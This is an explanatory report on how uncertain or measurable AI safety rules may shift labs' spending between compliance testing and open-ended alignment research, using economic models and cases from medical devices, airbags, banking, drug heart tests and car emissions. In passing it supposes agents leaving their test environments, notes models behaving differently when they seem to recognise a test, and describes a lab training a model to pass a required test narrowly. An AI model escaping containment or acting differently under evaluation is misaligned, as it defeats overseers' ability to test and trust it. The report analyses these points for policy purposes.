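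In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has not found that either company broke the law.

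The FTC doesn't need a new AI law to bring a case. If a lab assured customers that its agents couldn't leave their test environments and some agents did, the agency could ask whether the assurance was misleading. Investigators can also compare what labs did with the promises in the frameworks they publish under SB 53. The FTC has no list of tests that would protect a lab from such a case, and it doesn't require safety research in advance.

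A case can still end in very specific duties. The FTC often settles by ordering a company to set up a defined programme and submit to outside assessments, and its orders usually last twenty years. A lab under such an order would be more certain than its competitors about what the FTC required. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

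### What a lab can plan for

The table compares the main requirements and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | What a lab must produce | What remains open | How long it will last | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Risk framework, evaluations, incident reports | Which methods are state of the art | Act is permanent; technical standards may replace the code | Information demands, recalls, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
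| California's SB 53 | Public risk framework, model reports, incident reports | Tests, danger thresholds and safeguards | No end date, but Congress may override it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FTC's consumer protection powers | Nothing specific in advance | Almost everything | Permanent | Subpoenas, then court cases or orders |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Risk framework, audits, incident reports | Final text | Not law | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
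| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | What is reasonable, and who runs the tests | Not law | Power to block releases |

The head of safety at the imaginary lab could use this table to plan some hiring. The EU code, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all involve a risk framework and incident reports, so people who can write and maintain these documents will have work even if one of the three changes or disappears. The lab's ten testers will too, since a framework needs evaluation results. The lab can also set aside money for outside evaluators.

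Unsettled rules make it harder to justify a large investment in one particular test. A lab might spend a year building a facility for uplift studies, only for European regulators to prefer another method or for Congress to give the testing to national laboratories. Staff who can switch between kinds of tests are a safer investment than specialised equipment. Release dates are also uncertain, because a lab can't know whether a regulator will accept its test results or order more tests.

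This does little to help the thirty alignment researchers. No law on the list requires their work or reserves a minimum share of computing for it, though some researchers have proposed such a minimum. Their manager could argue that a duty of care will eventually require a better understanding of why models misbehave, but the finance department could reply that the Senate hasn't published a draft.

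The labs may fill some of the gaps themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Courts often look at industry practice when they decide what reasonable care requires, so the body's standards could make a vague duty easier to plan for. But courts can also find a whole industry careless, so a lab that meets the new standards can't be sure it has met its legal duty until a court or regulator accepts them.

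## How unclear rules change what firms spend

A lab that doesn't know what a coming rule will require can delay its safety spending until the rule is settled. It can also spend more than the rule is likely to require, so that it complies with any version, or decide that compliance costs too much and risk the penalty. Economists have modelled all three responses, and the models give some idea of when a firm will choose each one.

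The evidence comes from medical devices, cars and banks. Most of it concerns investment, approval times or lending in general, and none of it measures safety research at an AI lab. The closest case is American carmakers' work on airbags, because the uncertain rule was about a safety technology the companies were still developing.

### Waiting for the rule

Suppose a lab could spend 100 on a new safety method, such as a facility for testing whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. If the coming rule accepts the method, it will be worth 180 to the lab. If the rule requires something else, the method will be worth nothing. The lab puts the chance of acceptance at 0.6, so investing now is worth

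0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8.

That is a gain, and a lab that had to decide today would invest. But suppose the rule will come out in a year. The lab can wait, then spend the 100 only if the rule accepts the method. With a discount rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth

0.6 × (180 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 44.

Waiting is worth over five times as much as investing now, because a lab that waits never spends money on a method the rule rejects. If the lab were already certain the rule would accept its method, investing now would be worth 80 and waiting about 73, so it would invest immediately.

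Most of the jump from 44 to 80 comes from the rule being favorable rather than from certainty itself. If the regulator announced the rule today, the lab would have a 60 percent chance of gaining 80 and a 40 percent chance of learning that the method was useless. That prospect is worth 48 before the announcement, so hearing a year early is worth only about 4 to the lab. The chance that the lab invests is 60 percent either way, but early clarity brings the spending forward by a year. In this example uncertainty delays safety spending without reducing it, though if a legislature leaves a question open year after year, the delay may amount to a cancellation.

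Economists call this approach real options. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) set it out in a book on how firms decide when to invest. A financial option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and a firm that can put off a project has a similar right. If the firm invests now, it loses the chance to learn more before deciding, and it should count that loss as part of the project's cost.

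*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. Building now is worth $300, but waiting a year to see the price is worth $386. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales it would lose by waiting would outweigh the risk of a low price.

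Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm can delay the investment and can't recover the money once spent. Pindyck notes that spending on new workers may also be partly irreversible, because hiring, training and firing are expensive, so this applies to a lab's testers as well as its equipment. But if a rejected method were still worth about 90 in some other use, investing now would be as good as waiting. The lab should also invest now if having the method during the coming year were worth at least 36, perhaps because it needed the method to release a model safely. Without any such benefit, it should wait unless it is at least 93 percent sure that the method will satisfy the rule.

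Pindyck concludes that a government trying to encourage investment may achieve more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives or interest rates. Credibility matters because even a precise rule gives a lab a reason to wait if everyone expects the next Congress to replace it.

The argument applies most strongly to work whose value depends on what the rule requires. A study of why models deceive their users is about as useful under one testing requirement as under another, so a lab has little reason to delay it until the regulator decides. If labs did wait because the rules were unclear, they would probably delay compliance work before open-ended alignment research.

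### Doing more, or giving up

A firm can't wait when a duty already applies and only its content is unclear, as with a duty of reasonable care. It must choose how careful to be before it knows what a court will require. In their 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell found that this uncertainty can make firms either too careful or not careful enough. They followed it with an article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

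Suppose each unit of care costs a firm 1, and the penalty for falling short of the requirement is 60. If the firm knows that the requirement is 50 units, it spends 50 to avoid the penalty. Suppose instead that the requirement could be anywhere from 45 to 55 units, with every value equally likely. Each unit of care in that range reduces the chance of a penalty by a tenth, which saves 6 on average and costs only 1, so the firm spends 55.

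If the requirement could be anywhere from 30 to 70, full protection would cost 70, which is more than the penalty of 60. Stopping partway would be no better, because the first 30 units of care don't reduce the chance of a penalty. The firm does best to spend nothing on care and pay the penalty.

| Requirement lies between | Cost of meeting any requirement | Care the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
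| 45 and 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 41 and 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 39 and 61 | 61 | 0 |
| 30 and 70 | 70 | 0 |

A little uncertainty increases the firm's spending on care, but slightly more than the firm will tolerate reduces it to zero. The average requirement is 50 in every row, so the change comes from uncertainty, not stringency. Spending also depends on the penalty. The firm in the last row would spend 70 if the penalty were 120 instead of 60.

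Real firms wouldn't switch so abruptly. Some care pays for itself by keeping customers and staff, and a firm usually has some idea which requirements are more likely. But the example shows why sensible managers could disagree when surveyed about whether uncertainty raises or lowers spending.

Calfee and Craswell's general model replaces the fixed penalty with damages that depend on the harm. Let *x* be how risky the firm's conduct is, *B(x)* the firm's benefit from it and *L(x)* the expected harm to other people. *F(x)* is the chance that a court will find the conduct too risky. A firm that has to pay for all the harm when it loses in court can expect to gain

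*B(x) − F(x)L(x)*.

For society, the best level of risk is *x\**, the point where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. If the firm starts there and takes slightly more risk, its expected gain changes at the rate

*[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)*.

*L′* is the harm that one more unit of risk adds, and *F′* is how much that unit raises the chance of losing in court. The term before the minus sign is the added harm that the firm expects not to pay for, which gives it a reason to take less care. The term after the minus sign is the expected cost of being more likely to have to pay for all the harm, which gives it a reason to take more care. If the second term is larger, the firm is more careful than society would want.

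The way courts calculate damages can remove a firm's reason to be careful. Courts sometimes charge a firm only for the harm beyond what a careful firm would have caused, so a firm that narrowly misses the required level of care pays almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that under this rule, uncertainty can only make firms less careful. They also show that when firms face full damages, those that dislike risk are more inclined to take too much care.

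Their results complicate the common advice to raise penalties to make up for offenders who escape, for example, by doubling the penalty if a court catches half of them. When firms are already taking too much care because the standard is vague, doubling the penalty would make the excess worse, and the right penalty could even be smaller than the harm caused.

How regulators choose cases also affects what uncertainty costs a firm. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), legal scholars' summary of their own paper, concludes that more uncertainty hurts firms when larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement. A firm can be worse off because it spends more on care or pays more penalties, so the result alone doesn't show how safety spending changes.

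The same vague duty could produce opposite responses from an AI lab in different places. The EU's maximum fine, which grows with a company's turnover, would justify a lot of extra testing, while California's would justify very little if the fine were all the lab stood to lose. Legal risk remains even without a rule, as Rogers observes in *Regulating the Innovators* about medical devices that lost the legal protection of formal clearance.

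### Going first with a medical device

A firm facing an unclear approval process may prefer to let a competitor go first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, measured how much longer the first firm waits for approval. The FDA gives each type of high-risk medical device, such as a silicone breast implant, its own product code. The first device in a code spent 34 percent longer (about 7.2 months more) in approval than the first follow-on device.

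An earlier version of the study, in Stern (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, used 847 device approvals in 249 product codes, from applications that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007. Stern mainly compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first, adjusting for the year, the medical specialty, the firm's experience with the FDA and whether the device got an expedited review.

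New drugs showed the opposite pattern, with early entrants getting slightly faster approval. Drug trials usually follow the same three phases, and an application has well-defined parts. Device trials vary much more, since a device can go into the body in hundreds of ways, and when the first application arrives, the FDA often hasn't decided what evidence it wants.

The delay could have come from unfamiliar technology instead of unclear requirements, so Stern looked at heart devices that were first in a new product code but used technology the FDA already knew. The agency had approved implantable defibrillators since the 1980s, for example, but later gave some new designs their own codes. Being first in a code still added five to seven months, while being the first device of its general kind made no detectable difference once Stern accounted for the code. With only 183 devices in this part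 of the study, Stern could have missed an effect of new technology.

Publishing guidance shortened the wait for approval by about six months. Stern estimated this by matching devices with similar ones that had no guidance, because the FDA may have chosen to write guidance for devices that were getting easier to assess anyway. Average approval times fell from 15.4 months to 8.8 for drug-coated stents and from 11.8 to 9 for heart valves, but these averages come from very few devices. There were only fifteen applications after the guidance across all the device types Stern studied.

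The study measures approval times, not research spending. Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs a firm at least $6.7 million, about 7 percent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A cost that large could well deter some firms. Small private firms made up 7 to 17 percent of first entrants, depending on the definition, and 14 to 23 percent of later ones. The gap is in the direction Stern's theory predicts, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The data also leave out devices that firms abandoned before applying, where the loss of research would be clearest.

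Evidence on that last step is thin in Europe too. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026), a review of the region's device rules, the claim that regulatory delay reduces innovation rested until recently on companies' self-reports.

Like Stern's first entrants, an AI lab that submits a new kind of safety evidence would have to help the regulator work out how to judge it, and competitors could then copy the format. Published guidance would reduce this penalty for going first. It might also reduce the reward, since a lab that devised a better method than the one in the guidance would have to work through the same process with the regulator again.

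### The airbag

For about fifteen years, American carmakers did not know whether they would have to install passive restraints, mainly airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. The government proposed a requirement in 1969 and adopted one soon afterwards, then changed its terms and postponed its deadlines. In 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended it and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars.

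Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial in 1977 and issued a new requirement that would start with large cars in the 1982 model year and reach all cars by 1984. The Reagan administration delayed that requirement in April 1981 and rescinded it in October. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that the government hadn't properly justified the rescission. The Court counted about sixty official notices in the rule's history.

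General Motors had invested early in airbags. It built about a thousand Chevrolets with them for a trial in 1973, then offered them as an option on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976. Only about 10,000 buyers chose them, and the company withdrew the option. American carmakers didn't sell airbags to the public again until the mid-1980s.

The uncertain rule was only one of the programme's problems. General Motors did pay for the technology before the rule was settled, and the rule then disappeared, which seems to make a strong case for waiting. But few buyers asked for airbags, and carmakers worried about the cost and about lawsuits if a bag failed. The industry had also fought the requirement for years, so carmakers caused some of the uncertainty. An AI lab that lobbies against a bill and puts off its safety spending until the bill's fate is clear would similarly be adding to the uncertainty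 it is waiting out.

The rule also affected which technology the carmakers chose. When Adams issued the 1977 requirement, the government expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Automatic belts were cheaper, and a company that installed them would lose less if the government changed the rule again. Both technologies would have satisfied the law, so a count of compliant cars would not have shown the move away from airbags.

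In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year. Even this rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. The states didn't pass enough qualifying laws, and airbags spread. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in all its American-built cars by the 1990 model year. A more settled rule probably helped, but the rule also gave carmakers extra credit for airbags, and buyers had become more interested in safety. The effect of certainty can't be separated from the effects of the extra credit and buyers' interest in this case.

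### Mortgages with an unknown limit

Banks faced a much narrower uncertainty in 2011, when the Federal Reserve proposed a rule on which mortgages would protect the lender from certain lawsuits. One proposed test was the borrower's monthly debt payments as a share of income, but the proposal set no limit. Lenders guessed the limit would fall between 36 and 43 percent. The final rule, in January 2013, set it at 43 percent.

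In *Lending on hold*, Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2015) studied bank lending in the meantime. They measured each bank's uncertainty by the share of uncertain and negative words in its public comment letter on the proposal, using a set of more than 2,500 letters. They then compared the banks' lending month by month, using records of 1.86 million loans.

Banks that seemed more uncertain lent less than other banks and moved away from loans in the doubtful range. For a bank one standard deviation above average in uncertainty, the ratio of loans between 37 and 43 percent to the safest loans, those below 21 percent, fell by 31 percent. Across the whole market, the mix of loans moved back after the final rule. This is good evidence that the missing number mattered, since a general decline in banks' confidence wouldn't have ended the day the rule came out.

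The size of the effect is much less certain. The working paper puts the market-wide fall in the share of doubtful loans at 6 percent in one place and a third in another. The estimated drop in the number of new loans is about ten times larger when the sample includes banks that sent no letter, which the researchers counted as having no uncertainty. Banks may also have used negative words because they disliked the rule, not because they were unsure what it would be. To partly address this, the researchers used lawsuits from before 2004 to predict which banks would care most about legal protection, and found that banks with more past lawsuits cut lending more. In the journal version, Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016) describe a correlation and "suggestive evidence".

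The study covers bank lending rather than safety research, but AI labs may face a similar problem. The banks knew that a limit was coming and roughly where it would be set. Many kept lending but moved towards loans that would pass under any likely limit. A lab in the same position might favour tests that would qualify under every version of a bill, even if a test less certain to qualify would reveal more about the model.

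### Reporting too much

Banks also have to report transactions that might involve laundered money, and they can be fined if they don't. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that very large fines lead banks to report barely suspicious transactions, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the reports that matter.

Suppose it costs a bank $50 to file a report, and the fine for missing a real case is $100,000. The bank should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, the bank should report anything above 1 in 20,000. It then files many more reports, but most of the new ones are about innocent customers, and investigators have no more time to review them.

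Banks that report weak cases do more than the law requires, and the fine is a bigger reason for this than the vague word "suspicious". Clearer wording would help only if it let banks leave out weak cases without fear of a fine. A lab that might owe $1 million a day for missing a safety incident could likewise report every odd output. Its spending on compliance would rise, and the engineers writing the reports would have less time to study the serious incidents.

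Stricter supervision doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected Italian banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that weren't inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took some kind of action, and the increase wasn't limited to poor reports. Inspections may have made the requirement clearer as well as harder to ignore, because an inspector can show a bank what a useful report looks like and a larger fine can't.

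### When uncertainty raises research spending

Research can be an exception to the argument for waiting, because it often costs little compared with the investment that may follow. Suppose a lab can spend 10 now on early research into a safety method, and that without this research it won't be able to build the method next year. Building it would cost another 90. If the lab knows that the finished method will be worth 108, the research is worth

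(108 − 90) / 1.1 − 10 ≈ 6.

Now suppose the method will be worth 180 with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing. The average is still 108, but the research is now worth about 39, because the lab will build the method only if it turns out to be valuable. If the method will be worth 360 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, the average is again 108 and the research is worth about 64. Early research is therefore worth more when the outcome is more uncertain.

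Atanassov, Julio and Leng found a similar pattern in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, a study of American companies around elections for state governor. The dates of these elections are fixed in advance, so a weak economy can't cause them. Companies spent about 4.6 percent more on research and development in election years than in other years, and the increase was larger in close races. By contrast, earlier work by Julio and Yook, cited by Gissler and colleagues, found that firms' investment fell in election years. Firms may put off building a factory while continuing or expanding the research that will help them decide what to build.

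An election creates doubt about taxes, subsidies and many kinds of regulation at once, so the 4.6 percent isn't an estimate of what an unclear safety rule would do. The figures also don't separate safety research from other research. A lab might respond to political uncertainty by spending more on making its models more capable, which would lower the share it spends on safety.

Kwon and colleagues review several other studies that also find uncertainty doesn't always discourage innovation. Ettlie and Bridges found that suppliers to the food industry adopted more aggressive technology policies when their business environment was less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues found that German power companies didn't necessarily postpone investment while the rules of the European carbon market were unsettled, because they had strategic reasons to go ahead. In a survey of firms in 135 countries, Goel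 and Nelson found that firms facing more economic or political uncertainty were more likely to introduce new processes. None of these results concerns safety research, and other differences between countries might explain the survey result.

Kwon and colleagues' own results point the other way. They compared how often patents cited research papers on using nanomaterials to deliver drugs with how often they cited papers on synthetic biology, which redesigns living things. After the FDA's 2007 report left detailed guidance for later, patent citations to new nanomaterials papers fell relative to citations to synthetic biology papers, most of all for papers on emerging topics. Companies seem to have become slower to turn new science into products, which is different from cutting research, and the citation rates might have diverged for other reasons.

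Uncertainty can also change which work firms fund. Kwon and colleagues describe a study by Teeter and Sandberg of 300 organisations under Australia's clean energy law, which gave firms a lot of flexibility but left them unsure what was coming. The organisations favoured short-term investments over long-term ones. If AI labs reacted the same way, alignment projects that need several years could lose funding to work that would bring returns before the law changed again.

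## How measurable targets can displace open-ended research

A clear rule spares a lab the guesswork that comes with an unclear one, but it also shows managers exactly which work will keep the company out of trouble. They may then take people off research that no regulator has asked for. This crowding-out argument has four premises:

1. Safety staff and computing are scarce.
2. The law measures the compliance target and penalises a lab for missing it, but does neither for open-ended research.
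3. Managers therefore move staff and computing to the target.
4. Work on the target adds little to open-ended research.

If all four claims are true, a clear requirement reduces open-ended alignment research, even if total safety spending rises. Each claim is open to an objection.

A new testing requirement is more likely to crowd out open-ended research in its first year than in its fifth, unless the requirement keeps growing. If it takes effect in six months, a lab has little time to find experienced testers. Most of the people who know how to test a dangerous model are already on the safety team, and some of them are probably alignment researchers. With more time, a lab that needs fifteen testers can hire them. And with computing budgets growing as fast as Anthropic's, a test that strains the budget this year may be a minor expense next year.

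Labs also have reasons to do open-ended research even if no law requires it. Models that do what customers want sell better, and a lab known for good research can recruit more easily. The penalty for missing a target may be too small to outweigh these reasons, as California's $1 million penalty might be. But open-ended research has no deadline, and few people outside the lab would notice if it slowed down.

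Managers can protect research by separating it from testing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economic study of workers with several duties, found that an employer often does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. A lab could likewise have a testing team with strict targets and a research team with none. But whoever sets both teams' budgets would still answer to the regulator only for testing, and so may favor it over research.

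Compliance work can also help research. Someone running a required weapons test may notice that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise the test, which alignment researchers would want to know. Filling in a standard form is much less likely to reveal anything new.

### A model of two kinds of work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and good writing. (In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina passed students the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own rating.)

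The same reasoning applies to a lab, with the regulator in the employer's place. Let *r* be the number of people a lab has on open-ended research and *c* the number on compliance work. The lab chooses both numbers to make the following as large as possible:

60*r* − *r*²/2 + *pc* − *c*²/2 − (*r* + *c*)²/2.

The 60 stands for everything the lab gains from research without any law. The lab starts with its best projects, so each extra researcher adds a little less, which is why the formula subtracts *r*²/2. Compliance work earns *p* per person, mostly by avoiding penalties, and also has diminishing returns. The last term is the cost of drawing both groups from the same limited supply of staff and computing. This cost rises faster as the lab uses more of the supply.

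When *p* is 30, the lab does best with thirty researchers and no compliance workers. Adding either another researcher or a first compliance worker would add about 30, but the extra strain on the shared supply would cancel out that gain.

Suppose the regulator raises the penalty for missing the target, so that *p* becomes 60. The lab then values both kinds of work equally and puts twenty people on each. Its total safety staff grows from thirty to forty, but the number doing open-ended research falls from thirty to twenty. The lab values research as much as before but does less of it, because each person on compliance makes the remaining staff and computing more expensive to use.

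This result depends on staff being scarce. Without the last term, the lab would employ 60 researchers at either level of *p*. The result also depends on the two kinds of work not helping each other much. Even if staff are scarce, when each kind of work makes the other more productive, the formula needs an extra term such as 1.5*rc*, and raising *p* from 30 to 60 then increases the number of researchers from 36 to 40.

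| Assumption | Research, *p* = 30 | Research, *p* = 60 | Compliance, *p* = 30 | Compliance, *p* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce staff, no mutual help | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Scarce staff, weak mutual help (0.5*rc*) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Scarce staff, strong mutual help (1.5*rc*) | 36 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| No scarcity, no mutual help | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

If testing and research help each other only weakly, research still falls. The crowding-out argument fails only if the testers' help to researchers outweighs the staff and computing that testing takes from them, so an occasional useful discovery isn't enough to defeat it. In this example, the break-even point is a term of exactly 1*rc*.

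A regulator can also use the model to work out how strongly to reward compliance. In the first row, every two people on compliance displace one researcher. The best reward is therefore a compliance worker's value to the public minus half a researcher's, with both values excluding what the lab gains for itself. If those values are 70 and 40, the best reward is 50. If the researcher's value is 100 instead, the formula gives 20, which is too low to persuade the lab to do any compliance work, and the regulator would do better to have no target.

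Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that an employer should pay a fixed wage, with no bonus for measurable duties, when a job is worthless without some duty the employer can't measure and all the duties compete for the same effort. They used this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder chasing the bonus might do careless work that the homeowner couldn't easily detect. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such terms because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality.

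Under most legal targets, unlike a bonus, a lab that has passed a test usually earns nothing by passing it again. In the first row of the table, a law requiring exactly ten people's worth of compliance work would reduce research from thirty to twenty-five, and a larger penalty would not reduce it further. The loss can keep growing if the requirement grows, as it may under the EU code, which requires labs to keep up with the state of the art.

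### A heart test for new drugs

Drug companies have had a measurable safety target of this kind since 2005. It concerns the QT interval, which is roughly the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which can lead to torsades de pointes, an abnormal heart rhythm that can be fatal. Regulators began to focus on the problem in the 1990s, after otherwise healthy people died while taking the antihistamine Seldane, according to *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*.

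The guideline, ICH E14, comes from an international council of regulators and drug companies. In the full test, as described in *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025), healthy volunteers take a high dose of the drug, a placebo, and an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval slightly. The antibiotic shows whether the study can detect a small effect. The company has to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an average increase of 10 milliseconds or more. Regulators don't automatically reject a drug that fails, but its maker usually has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

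The target seems to have prevented the harm it was aimed at. Drugs that lengthened the QT interval had been among those most often withdrawn or restricted after going on sale, as *An open-label, multicenter, phase Ib study investigating the effect of apalutamide* notes. Ji and colleagues report that no drug has left the US market because of torsades de pointes since the FDA adopted the guideline, though the review they cite dates from 2013. Companies have also learned to avoid molecules likely to block the heart-cell channel most often responsible.

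It is much less clear what the test displaced. Ji and colleagues, who all work at the FDA, acknowledge concerns among scientists that the focus on the QT interval has led companies to choose worse drugs, abandon promising ones or overlook other kinds of toxicity. Overlooking other toxicity is the closest of the three to crowding out, because it would mean that attention to one measured danger came at the expense of others. The paper gives no figures for any of these effects. Such losses would be hard to count, since a molecule that a company drops in the laboratory never appears in a trial.

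Some of the loss may come from companies treating the 10-millisecond limit as stricter than it is. An average increase of that size isn't considered dangerous in healthy people, and the guideline was mainly meant to help decide which drugs needed closer monitoring in large trials. A company that discarded every molecule likely to exceed the limit would be doing more than regulators asked. An AI lab could make the same mistake if its lawyers treated a threshold for further study as a reason to cancel a project.

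The heart test also led to research that made it cheaper. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* describes a consortium of companies, universities and regulators that supports research on cardiac safety. In one study bearing the consortium's name, volunteers took drugs known to lengthen the interval, and the results supported replacing the full test with measurements from early trials. The newer method relates the change in the interval to the amount of drug in the blood, so it gets more information from each volunteer.

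Regulators accepted this method as a main analysis in December 2015. In the studies that used it, the median number of volunteers was 67 percent lower where each volunteer took one treatment, and 35 percent lower where each took all the treatments in turn. The full test's share of the reports the FDA reviewed fell from 75 percent in 2016 to 41 percent in 2023. But the number of full tests hardly changed, because companies submitted more reports overall, so the savings came mainly from smaller studies.

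Companies ran 134 full tests in or after 2016, and in 72 percent of those cases they hadn't asked to use early-trial data, the easier option. Many may not have qualified, since qualifying normally requires giving volunteers at least twice the highest exposure expected in patients. But in two cases the FDA had already agreed to the alternative, and the company ran the full test anyway. Companies can keep putting resources into a familiar target after a regulator has stopped insisting on it.

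The target therefore did contribute to research, but mostly on how to measure the QT interval. The equivalent in the imaginary lab would be the weapons testers inventing a faster test. This would free some staff and computing for the alignment researchers, if managers chose to give it to them, but with the heart test, regulators took ten years to get that far.

### Better scores without better products

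A company can sometimes meet a target by improving its score without making the product safer. The public then gets a product that is less safe than its score indicates. This is a different problem from crowding out research, because it may take very little money or staff away from research.

In 2007 the EU announced that new cars would have to emit no more than 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average, with a looser limit for makers of heavier cars. The rule became fully binding in 2015. A company whose cars still emitted 146 grams, the average in 2007, would have owed about €1,280 for every car it sold.

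Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, studied car sales in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011. Official emissions fell by 14 percent in the four years after the announcement, and most carmakers reached the limit well before they had to. The technology had improved, according to the official ratings, and the reductions did not come from selling smaller or less powerful cars.

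Reynaert then compared those ratings with cars' fuel use on the road, based on drivers' fuel purchases and odometer readings. In the official ratings, technology improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster after the announcement than before. On the road, the increase was only about 0.7 points. So about 30 percent of the extra progress was real, and the other 70 percent came from gaming the test. Carmakers chose a single car for the test and prepared it with tape, special tyres and software that ran the engine differently.

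Fuel efficiency on the road still improved faster than before. National car taxes also changed after 2007, so Reynaert used a model of the car market to isolate the effect of the EU rule. In the model, the rule reduced actual emissions by 5 percent, against a target of 18 percent. A single limit for light and heavy cars would have reduced them by 11 percent. Stronger enforcement would have made cars more expensive, but Reynaert estimates that the policy would then have done more good than harm.

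The study doesn't measure whether carmakers neglected other research to meet the limit. Gaming displaced real reductions in emissions because it was a cheaper way to comply. An AI lab could similarly train a model on questions resembling those in a required test, so that it refused those questions but still answered slightly different ones. That might take two engineers a week, and the thirty alignment researchers could carry on as before, but the law would have made the model very little safer.

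Scores can also become misleading without anyone intending to cheat. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older rules, banks needed the same amount of capital for every loan in a broad category. Basel II, an international standard that took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and required less capital for safer loans. A bank could therefore save money if its model made its loans look safe.

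*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual way German banks adopted the system. Supervisors had to approve each model, so a bank moved its loans over one group at a time. Two banks might therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of defaulting, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. If the banks were estimating honestly, that difference shouldn't have affected their estimates.

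Banks' estimates of the chance that a borrower would default were 22 to 29 percent lower when their capital requirements depended on those estimates. If one bank put a firm's chance of default at 1 percent, a bank that stood to gain from a low estimate would have put it between 0.7 and 0.8 percent. Yet banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew how risky the loans were. The underestimates were also largest where banks had the most to gain, such as when they were short of capital.

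The underestimates were worse among loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the estimate for that borrower didn't change significantly, so banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates on loans they already held. The models seem to have become less accurate once capital depended on them. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

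The reform did achieve some of its aims. Banks that adopted the new system increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that didn't, and they favoured firms with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended. But they held much less capital to absorb losses than regulators had planned. If the calculation had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

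Banks built these models because they had expertise that supervisors mostly lacked. Laws such as California's SB 53 let AI labs design their own tests for the same reason. The German evidence is a warning about that arrangement, but it also suggests a partial remedy. The same banks' estimates didn't have the same bias for loans still under the old system, where the estimates had no consequences. A regulator might learn more about an AI model if some tests carried no penalty, even if that meant running fewer tests.

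### How the form of a rule changes research

The 90 percent rule for American power stations shows how a measurable target can affect what people invent. Burning coal produces sulphur dioxide, and scrubbers can remove most of it from the smoke. From the late 1970s, most new coal-fired plants had to have scrubbers that removed 90 percent of it, though cleaner plants had to remove only 70 percent. The rule was partly meant to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, because plants might otherwise have met the limits by switching to cleaner coal.

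A 1990 law replaced the requirement with a market in permits. From 1995, the plants that the law first covered needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they released, and they could sell any permits they didn't use. A plant whose coal would produce 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber could cut its emissions from 1,000 tons to 500 by replacing a 90 percent scrubber with a 95 percent one. It would then have 500 permits to sell, worth $50,000 a year at $100 each, whereas it would have gained nothing from the improvement under the old rule.

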